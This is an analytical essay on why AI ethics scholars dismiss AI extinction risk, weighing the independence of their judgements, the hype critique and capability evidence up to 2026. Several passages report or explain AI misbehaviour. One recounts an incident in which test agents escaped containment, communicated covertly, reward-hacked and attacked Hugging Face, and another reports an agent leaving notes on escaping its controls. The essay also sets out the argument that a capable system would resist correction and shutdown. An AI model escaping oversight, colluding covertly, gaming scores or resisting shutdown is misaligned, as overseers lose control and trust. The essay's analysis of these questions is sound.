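# Why many AI ethics and technology scholars reject AI extinction risk, and how independent their judgements are

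## Who the critics are and what they reject

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies and some of the field's most cited scientists signed a statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Many scholars who study the effects of AI on society disagreed. Some called the danger imaginary, some said talk of it drew attention away from people whom AI systems were already harming, and others said the companies gained from the fear. The agreement of so many informed people seems to be evidence against the risk, but how strong that evidence is depends on what each of them rejects and on whether they reached their conclusions separately or took them from one another.

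### The research communities

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and the harms AI does now, such as a welfare algorithm wrongly cutting off payments or face recognition failing on darker skin. Since 2018 it has had two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 937 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers, published up to July 2025, with 1,780 papers on AI safety, which is research on making advanced AI reliable and controllable. Most of the safety papers came from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The study found, from titles and abstracts, that ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers with dangers that more capable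 systems might bring. Both groups dealt with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Other critics come from science and technology studies (STS), the social and historical study of how people make and use science and technology. Its sociologists, historians and anthropologists publish largely in their own journals and in books, so a count of two conferences misses most of them. Their field is still related to AI ethics, which Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, trace to STS, critical theory and work on algorithmic bias. They trace AI safety to control problems that engineers posed in the mid-twentieth century. They trace its present form to the "rationality" community, whose members gather largely online around methods of clear thinking, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the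 most good. They add that, in many cases, members of AI ethics and AI safety have never had a substantive exchange.

Several non-profit institutes bring the critics' research to legislators and the press. The AI Now Institute studies how AI affects society, with particular attention to the market power of large companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after her disputed exit from Google. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions by European authorities and firms.

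None of these bodies represents a whole field, and most work in AI ethics doesn't address extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish "radical confrontation", in which one side tries to discredit the other, from "disengagement", in which researchers decline to discuss the tension at all. The difference matters when counting opinions, because if a scholar audits hiring software and never mentions extinction, we can't tell how probable she thinks it is.

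### What extinction risk from AI means

Writers on the subject describe two routes to extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise both in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are academic philosophers, but Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. On the misuse route, people kill with the help of AI, deliberately or by accident. For example, a language model might guide a small group through making a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. To show how close such uses are to ordinary research, they cite a 2022 demonstration that a program for finding medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

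On the loss-of-control route, which gets more attention, the AI itself is the danger. The argument starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Whatever goal a system has, staying in operation and gaining resources will help it succeed, so a capable system would tend to resist its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. If systems also learn to improve themselves, they could quickly surpass human abilities, and people might then be unable to stop a system with the wrong goal.

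Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who says his heart is on the AI safety side, reduces the case for extinction risk to a few premises in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He holds that people can build machines vastly better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires, that they can do so fairly soon, and that such a machine may develop goals at odds with human welfare unless its makers take care to prevent it. He grants that the last premise is not proven but thinks it foolish to ignore. A critic can doubt that such machines are possible, that they are near, or that they would have goals that put humans in their way.

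*Existential risk* is a wider term than extinction risk. It also covers any permanent collapse or loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A scholar may therefore fear that AI will entrench tyranny and still find the idea of extinction absurd. Swoboda and colleagues point out that both sides use the terms loosely, which makes some disagreements look larger or smaller than they are.

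### The letters of 2023

The dispute reached the general public through two short documents. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They listed propaganda, job automation and "loss of control of our civilization" among the dangers, but did not use the word "extinction". Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 1,000 early signatories; the total has since passed 31,000.

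The letter cites in support *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors warned about ever larger language models. On 31 March DAIR (2023) published their reply, in which they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that distinguish synthetic media from real, but complained that the signatories had steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They were worried about the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands, and they blamed the people and companies behind the systems for all of these harms. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, similarly objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and described AI in a way that benefited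 the institute's supporters.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatures. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In the same release the Center acknowledged that people must deal with the harms AI already does. Critics responded within days, some within hours.

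Two weeks later FAccT met in Chicago, with 828 attendees from 35 countries according to CASMI, a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University. The conference's executive committee and, eventually, more than 250 members of its community signed their own statement, in which they urged policymakers to use existing research on AI harms. They neither affirmed nor denied that AI could cause extinction. Gebru and Sarah Myers West of AI Now signed, as did David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who both work on AI safety and take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously. Signing the statement therefore did not imply rejecting extinction risk.

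### Four claims in one dismissal

In their replies to the two letters, critics made four different claims, often several in one breath:

- (a) Extinction by AI is very improbable.
- (b) Nobody can meaningfully estimate how probable it is.
- (c) It deserves less attention than the harms AI does now.
- (d) Talk of it serves companies or an ideology.

Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, asserted (a) two days after the May statement. She put the probability of a "Terminator scenario" at "close to zero", according to LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction labelled ‘publicity stunt’* (2023). Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at Sheffield, was blunter in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*: "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He makes two claims here, and the second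 doesn't prove the first, since a danger may exist before anyone has evidence of it. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who deny the risk rarely explain where the argument for it fails. This may be partly because a reaction quote leaves no room for reasons. Swoboda and colleagues found few academic papers that set out the critics' case at length, and took most of their material from interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. One critic they quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, does give a reason. She doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

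Some remarks that sound like (a) are narrower. In the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes current AI as "nowhere near capable enough" for such disasters. That is a judgement about the systems of 2023, and even if it is right, later systems might be capable enough.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor later became the leading exponents of (b). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they call subjective estimates of the risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none for human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a dependable theory, as astronomers can for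 asteroid impacts because the system is purely physical, but no such theory exists for technical progress and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgement backed by a good track record, but for practical purposes a track record can't reveal overestimates of very rare events. They illustrate this by comparing a perfect forecaster with one who never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster was worse.

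They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Taken strictly, (b) means that nobody can estimate the probability, so "close to zero" is as unfounded as 10 per cent. A critic who holds both (a) and (b) therefore needs to explain how they fit together. Narayanan and Kapoor partly do this by giving reasons to think that published estimates run too high, but that argument moves from (b) towards (a) and needs its own support.

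Claim (c) concerns priorities, and one can hold it while accepting that the danger exists. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Narayanan took this position on the day of the May statement, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that the advances of that year had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but concluded, "Other AI risks are as important, and are much more urgent." They argued that most signatories themselves thought runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, whereas present systems were already doing harm that governments could reduce at once. In comments on the March letter publicised by the AI Now Institute, Myers West said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and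 enforcement we need". Whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other is an empirical question, separate from which of them deserves more.

Claim (d) is about motives and beneficiaries. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, said of the May statement, "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In their March reply, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors had instead placed the hypothetical risks at the centre of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions.

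Claims (c) and (d) can both be true even if AI does go on to kill everyone. Thorburn and colleagues say that talk of existential risk helps technology companies shape regulation, recruit staff and attract investment, but companies could gain these benefits even if the danger is real. Claim (d) can still weaken testimony. If a chief executive gains from the fear, his signature is weaker evidence that the danger is real. This doesn't apply to every signatory. Hinton had already left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and several others were academics in fields such as pandemics and climate change.

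The strength of (c), however, depends on how large and near the risk is. Lazar and colleagues could rank extinction below present harms partly because they thought it was distant. A year later, Häggström reported that estimates of the time until AI rivals humans, which had been decades in 2020, were now often under ten years. If the shorter estimates are right, the ranking is harder to defend, though it may still hold if we know how to address present harms but not how to prevent extinction.

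Individual critics usually hold more than one of these positions. In May 2023, responding to Hinton's public warnings, Wachter and her Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt wrote that people should notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today, which combines (a) and (c) (Mittelstadt and Wachter 2023). In June, Wachter added the charge of a "publicity stunt", which is (d). Narayanan has argued for (b) and (c), and has disputed the capabilities of the systems then in use. A count of scholars who "dismiss" extinction risk therefore includes people with quite different positions, and only those who hold (a) are saying that extinction will almost certainly not happen.

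### Separate judgements and shared ones

If ten people each inspect a bridge and declare it safe, their agreement is better evidence than if all ten had relied on the same inspector's report. Suppose a competent inspector misses a fatal crack one time in ten. Two inspectors working independently will both miss it one time in a hundred, but ten people who rely on one report will all miss it whenever its author does, which is one time in ten.

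The report in that example is a *common source*, a text or person that several people got the same argument or belief from. Judgements can also be linked without any copying. If all ten inspectors had climbed down, but had all studied at one engineering school that never taught them to look for corrosion below the waterline, each would check honestly and miss the same fault. Their schooling is a *common cause*, a shared circumstance that inclines several people to the same belief. Judgements are *independent* when their errors are not linked in either way. Agreement alone does not show a link, since ten good inspectors will also agree about a sound bridge.

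People whose judgements are linked can still be right. If they all rely on one report, that report may be excellent, and a reader who reworks its calculations adds a check of her own. But linked judgements provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and statisticians can estimate how many independent judgements a linked group is equivalent to.

The critics of 2023 may have influenced one another, and their views may also have common causes. DAIR published the reply to the March letter, and Baker, who spoke against the May statement, worked there. Lazar sat on FAccT's executive committee and wrote with Narayanan, who wrote with Kapoor. These ties are weak evidence of influence, because people who agree for separate reasons also seek one another out. Possible common causes include training in the social study of technology, which many critics share, and a grievance that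 some share. Thorburn and colleagues note that companies fired people who had raised concerns about algorithmic harm, and that some of the same companies now invest heavily in AI safety.

People who fear extinction are linked in the same ways. Häggström advises newcomers to begin with either *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and readers persuaded by the same book share a source. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the people who become AI researchers are those who believe AI can change the world, and that forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruism, so averaging their estimates may only reproduce a shared bias. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to scholars who chose their field because they distrusted technology companies.

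A critic's independence can also vary from claim to claim. A sociologist may have arrived at (c) through years of interviews with the workers who filter violent images out of AI systems, but taken (a) from a colleague's article.

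## The critique of AI hype

An argument about hype can support two of the critics' claims, that extinction by AI is very improbable (a) and that talk of it serves companies or an ideology (d). Critics argue that companies exaggerate what their systems are, and that people who fear those systems have believed the exaggeration. Part of the argument is linguistic and concerns what a computer can learn from text, and the rest is commercial and concerns who gains when the public overrates these systems. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots* and a reply to the pause letter, has worked on both parts.

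### What a model can learn from text

The linguistic argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, objected to researchers and journalists who wrote that new language models "understood" what they processed (Bender and Koller, 2020). They argued that a language model, which they defined as a system trained only to predict strings of text, has no way to learn what the text means, however much of it there is.

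Bender and Koller's argument depends mostly on their definitions. *Form* is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to an intent it can convey, and understanding e means recovering i from it. Listeners do this with the help of a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which links the expressions of a language to their conventional meanings, S. Someone who hears "Open the window!" knows its conventional meaning from English, and uses the room and the speaker to work out which window is meant and whether it's a joke. A body of text contains only members of E and doesn't show which members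 of S or I they go with, so they conclude that no learner can recover either relation from text alone.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which words tend to follow which, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well because it only has to be friendly and coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus, which has never connected the word "coconut" with any object, replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A is satisfied because she reads meaning into it. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus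 can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

In another thought experiment, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers store their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to execute a program and give the output. Bender and Koller say this test would be unfair because the code alone doesn't contain the information the model would need. They think English text has the same limitation when a model has no access to the world the text describes.

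So the argument makes a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about the word "meaning". Bender and Koller expected a system that had learnt only form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep saying new things about a changing world and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Such a system might still score well on tasks where nobody expects perfection, and they gave examples of models that scored well for bad reasons. Google's BERT, for instance, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered questions that made the verbal cues it had relied on useless.

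Bender and Koller also set limits on their argument. It doesn't apply to a model that learns from text together with photographs, questions with marked answers, or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state which output a program should give for a particular input. They accepted that a learner might conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, if its developers had equipped it to interpret them.

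### Stochastic parrots

The following year, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), presented at the FAccT conference, brought the idea to a much wider public. Much of the paper covers problems unrelated to meaning. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It warns that nobody can inspect training data on this scale, and that text from the internet over-represents people who already have power. It also criticises researchers for spending their effort on beating tests of understanding with systems that didn't understand.

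"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". It argues that readers don't notice because people understand one another's words by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and purposes, and they do the same when there is no speaker. A fluent paragraph from a machine therefore seems to come from somebody, and its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

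Their examples are of software that does serious harm without understanding anything. Facebook's translation software once translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Extremists could also fill message boards with machine-generated posts to make a recruit feel surrounded by people who agreed with him.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is about language models in 2020 and doesn't discuss extinction. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender says it "was not a paper about 'AI' at all", since she rejects that term for any technology. She adds that most language models of the time weren't yet producing text for the public. In June 2026 she told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the phrase "stochastic parrots" had only ever referred to large language models that generate text, according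 to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026). A critic needs further premises to get from the paper to a view on extinction.

### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

Some of those premises come from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* he criticised *criti-hype*, his word for criticism that repeats a seller's inflated claims about a technology while condemning it. For example, a critic who warns that an app controls people's minds has accepted what its makers tell advertisers. Vice later applied the word to the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system as capable as people across most tasks, would launch nuclear weapons or turn everybody into paperclips.

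Vinsel's main target was his own profession. In a later essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complains that progressive academics publicly condemn the harms of technology but choose to study the newest, most hyped inventions, which harm hardly anyone because hardly anyone uses them yet. He wants them to begin with things that are hurting people now. This advice about what to study is close to claim (c), that extinction deserves less attention than present harms. It does not establish whether a particular warning is false, because a seller's claim can be inflated in one year and accurate a few years later.

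*The AI Con* (2025), which Bender and Alex Hanna finished in late 2024, combines the linguistic and commercial arguments. Hanna is a sociologist who used to work at Google and is now director of research at DAIR. They define hype as exaggeration that makes people feel they must buy or invest early or miss out, and they call "AI" itself "a marketing term". In their view it covers several unlike kinds of automation, including screening job applicants, matching faces and generating text. Using one name for all of them makes each seem cleverer, since a buyer who has chatted with a fluent program will more readily trust another one to decide who gets welfare benefits.

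In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat talk of extinction as part of the marketing of AI. The book opens in late 2023 at a forum in the US Senate, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their *p(doom)*, the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call such figures fantasy and the discussion of them "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing daily harms. As an example of those harms, they describe the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 because of a false face match when she was eight months pregnant.

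According to a netwars review, *The AI Con* (2025) treats people who promise an AI utopia ("boosters") and people who fear an AI catastrophe ("doomers") as two sides of one coin. It also doubts that the doomers are sincere. In a passage that Eye quotes, it says that people worried about humanity's future should be doing all they can to cut carbon emissions, but are instead racing to build models that use ever more energy. This criticism is fair to companies that warn of AI while building it, but less fair to Yoshua Bengio, who signed a letter asking them to stop.

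### The inference, step by step

None of these works sets out the whole route from parrots to advertising in one place. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn which forms of words go together, and don't learn what the words mean.
2. A system that grasps no meaning understands nothing and intends nothing.
3. A system that intends nothing has no goals.
4. A system without goals can't turn against people.
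5. Warnings that it might are therefore false, and because they make the product look powerful, they work as advertising.

The premise that models learn only form was a reasonable description of BERT. Since then, companies have added training stages that reward a model when, for example, its code passes a set of tests. This is a large change by Bender and Koller's own definitions, because they define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, which is what a test checks. A critic can answer that the reward doesn't convey what any person meant. That may well be true of conversation, but the objection is much less convincing for code or anything else a machine can check by running it.

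Whether a system "understands" depends on the definition. If understanding means recovering a speaker's intent, a system that can't do that doesn't understand, but it may be able to do many other things. Bender and Hanna mention that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, and nobody thinks a calculator understands numbers.

The step from intentions to goals depends on which sense of "goal" is meant. In the full sense, having a goal means wanting something, but in a thinner sense it means adjusting to changed circumstances so as to reach the same result. A chess program has no wishes, but if its opponent blocks an attack on one side of the board, it will attack on the other. The loss-of-control argument relies only on the thinner sense, because staying in operation and gaining resources help a system reach its result whether or not it wants anything. So showing that a machine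 has no wishes doesn't show that it has no goals of the dangerous kind.

Even a machine with no goals in either sense could help kill everyone, because people supply the goals in cases of misuse. Bender made a related point on a podcast in May 2026, when she disputed the idea that the more intelligent species always dominates: "There's plenty of viruses and bacteria that can take us out" (Bender and Hanna 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). This is a good reply to the claim that domination requires intelligence. But viruses are dangerous even though they understand nothing, so a lack of understanding doesn't make software safe either.

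The main objection to the whole chain is that harm requires competence, and understanding matters only if competence depends on it. The critics' best reply is that competence does depend on understanding. The octopus can't help with the bear because the situation is unlike any it has overheard. Bender and her co-authors would expect a language model to fail in the same way on a long task in an unfamiliar place, where small errors add up and no sympathetic reader fills the gaps. Taking over anything is a task of that sort, with people resisting at every stage. Hanna's objection to the label "AI" supports this reply. System Malfunction's *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026) reports that, at a talk in Toronto in June 2026, she said the label misleads people into thinking that a program that produces believable text must also be good at mathematics or at giving advice.

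This reply is serious, and it frees the argument from a dispute over definitions. It also makes the argument depend on how well the systems perform, which was guesswork in 2020 but which researchers can now measure.

The conclusion about advertising is the weakest part of the critique. Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers believe their own marketing, and say what matters is that it helps them sell. That is a claim about the warning's effects, and it leaves open whether the warning is true. The advertising also seems to have had some odd results. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, and that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligent systems.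 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw this as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing shortly before a share sale. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A company might still gain from all this, but a product that its own staff call uncontrollable may put customers off.

Supporters of AI also accuse people who warn about it of hype. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* faults the pause letter, much as Bender did, for offering rhetorical questions and no evidence, and quotes Vinsel in support. But it complains that alarmists treat an emerging technology unfairly. If we discount warnings because they help companies sell their products, we should also discount reassurance that helps them avoid regulation.

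### What the critique gets right

Bender and Koller's advice to distrust test scores has held up. For a time, the figure companies quoted most when they claimed progress in coding was the score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for a model to repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test and stopped using it as a measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that the auditors found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Having seen the answers makes a model look better than it is, and faulty tests make it look worse, so the audit discredits the scores without showing that models can't code.

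Scores can also depend on how a test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 99.9 per cent with software that OpenAI had helped design to manage the model's working notes. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which the foundation uses to compare models. Readers who saw only OpenAI's announcement that the model "saturates" the test would have had a flattering picture of its performance.

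The returns to companies that buy AI have also been modest. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using other software), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is good evidence against executives' promises of quick profits. It is less relevant to extinction risk, because a firm may fail to profit from a capable tool for many reasons, including slow reorganisation and the cost of checking the tool's work.

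The critics are right, then, that the people who sell AI overstate it, and that outsiders should check their claims. Stories of danger are also sometimes overstated. In February 2026 Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, ran an article about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents posted messages to one another. The article was called "Moltbook Is Pure 'AI' Hype", with the subheading "Are 'AI' agents really plotting our downfall?"

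### What the systems could do by 2026

Results can still be impressive after the claims about them are checked. The 62.7 per cent score looks poor beside OpenAI's headline figure, but it is remarkable given that the best score was about half of one per cent when the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Since players must work out unfamiliar rules, a system that only repeated what it had seen should do badly on the test. Six months of attention from wealthy companies surely helped, but the standard software was the same for everyone.

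METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026, METR's chart showed at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are rough. METR cut some recent values by up to a fifth after correcting its method, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model that succeeds only half the time is also not a reliable worker. Still, the critics' best reason to expect failure was that errors accumulate over a long task, and the task length at which models fail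 half the time has grown many times over in three years.

The bear question is also no longer good evidence, because present-day chatbots give sensible advice about sticks and bears, whatever they do or don't understand. Bender and Koller could fairly respond that their argument doesn't cover such systems, which learn from more than string prediction. But then the argument doesn't show what current systems can't do, and the inference from it about extinction risk lacks a premise.

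Some people in AI ethics saw the difficulty early. In ChatGPT's first year, Kristian Lum, a statistician then at the University of Chicago and involved in running FAccT, warned that her own field could lose credibility if it kept "pushing the snake oil narrative about" language models, in a statement reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*. She thought it absurd to deny that the models were powerful when anyone with a phone could find out in ten minutes, and she thought their power made research into present harms more urgent. Lum keeps (c) but gives up the claim that the systems don't work. *On Flocks*, by the industry critic who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, makes a smaller adjustment by replacing the parrot image with "stochastic flocks" to describe agents.

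### The attack on Hugging Face

Rogue AI systems stopped being hypothetical in at least one respect in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it thought was isolated. Some of the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Margaret Mitchell was its chief ethics scientist in 2023). According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that unknown autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden message board and roughly 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

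OpenAI attributed what happened to extreme persistence on difficult tasks, unauthorised communication and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. According to early reports, the agents stole the answers to their test. But METR, which examined the records independently, concluded in August that the agents had used the attack mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

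The incident doesn't show that the agents understood or wanted anything in Bender and Koller's sense, but it does show that they had goals in the thinner sense. They got around barriers that people had set up to contain them and kept pursuing a result by means nobody had asked them to use. A lack of understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that a system won't go rogue, since this behaviour can be explained without supposing that the agents understood anything. The incident is much weaker evidence for extinction risk. The agents had the limited aim of a better test score, they didn't resist being shut down as far as anyone has reported, and people stopped them.

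It also supports part of the critics' case. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writes in a column the Korea Times reprinted that OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act. That is a failure by managers, the sort the *Stochastic Parrots* team had in mind when they wrote, in their 2023 reply to the pause letter, published by DAIR, that accountability lies with the builders of a system and never with the system itself.

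### What critics said in 2026

Bender and Hanna gave their fullest account of rogue agents shortly before the attack, in a 4 May 2026 episode of their podcast about a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders had held in the Senate. On the panel David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had also signed the FAccT community's 2023 statement, said that the danger came from autonomous agents and not from chatbots. On the podcast Bender replied that an agent was a "synthetic text extruding machine" connected to other programs, and that these connections let it take "random actions". Hanna added that it all depended on how much control people had given up.

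Hanna's remark fits the July attack well, because OpenAI had given its agents tools and then monitored them poorly. Bender's remark doesn't fit, because it made the danger seem small by using the word "random", which does not describe hundreds of agents that share messages and break into a chosen company.

The three speakers' remarks cover all four claims. Maréchal came closest to (a), the claim that extinction is very improbable, when she spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus that this actually is cuckoo". There is no such consensus. Many of the field's leading scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought the risk low but not absurd. Bender, more modestly, asked why nobody had mentioned the scientists who call the idea nonsense. Both used the number of dissenters as evidence, so it matters how many of those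 dissenters reached their view independently.

Bender's complaint that Sanders had jumped from a frightening possibility to something already happening is a cautious version of (b), the claim that nobody can estimate the probability. *The AI Con* goes further and treats every p(doom) as fantasy. Hanna argued for (c) when she regretted that Sanders had mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Claim (d) came up most often. Maréchal pointed to the money effective altruists were spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Hanna made much the same argument in a talk in Toronto the following month. The report of that talk quotes Bender as saying there is "not a lot of daylight" between those who promise AI will solve every problem and those who say it will kill everyone, because both believe it is inevitable and about to become enormously powerful.

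Bender and Hanna said all this in May and June, before the attack, so we know what they expected of agents but not whether the attack changed their minds. Gebru's 2025 praise on the cover of *The AI Con* also came before the attack.

Commentators who did respond to the attack mostly accepted that it had happened but disputed how to describe it. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI "going rogue" let the companies blame the model for an experiment they had bungled. He suspected that the phrase might also be meant to make people less clear about what AI can do. Olson accepts the scale of the attack but warns against describing it in terms of human feelings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave such critics another example when he called the attack "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini 2026,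 *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), which makes it sound like an event that no one was responsible for.

Klingebiel and Olson had no need to revise anything, because neither had argued that AI agents can't act against their makers' wishes. Maréchal's version of the argument is harder to defend. She had said in May that debates about nuclear weapons never treat the bombs as having agency, and that the debate about AI should likewise be about the people who build and use it. This still works as a rule for assigning blame, but it fails as a description of the hazard because an AI agent, unlike a bomb, can get out of a test environment on its own.

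### The charge of denial

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought that many educated people had refused to learn anything from the attack. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the same month, he describes the hostile replies to his post on the social network Bluesky about a Reuters report. According to the report, an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

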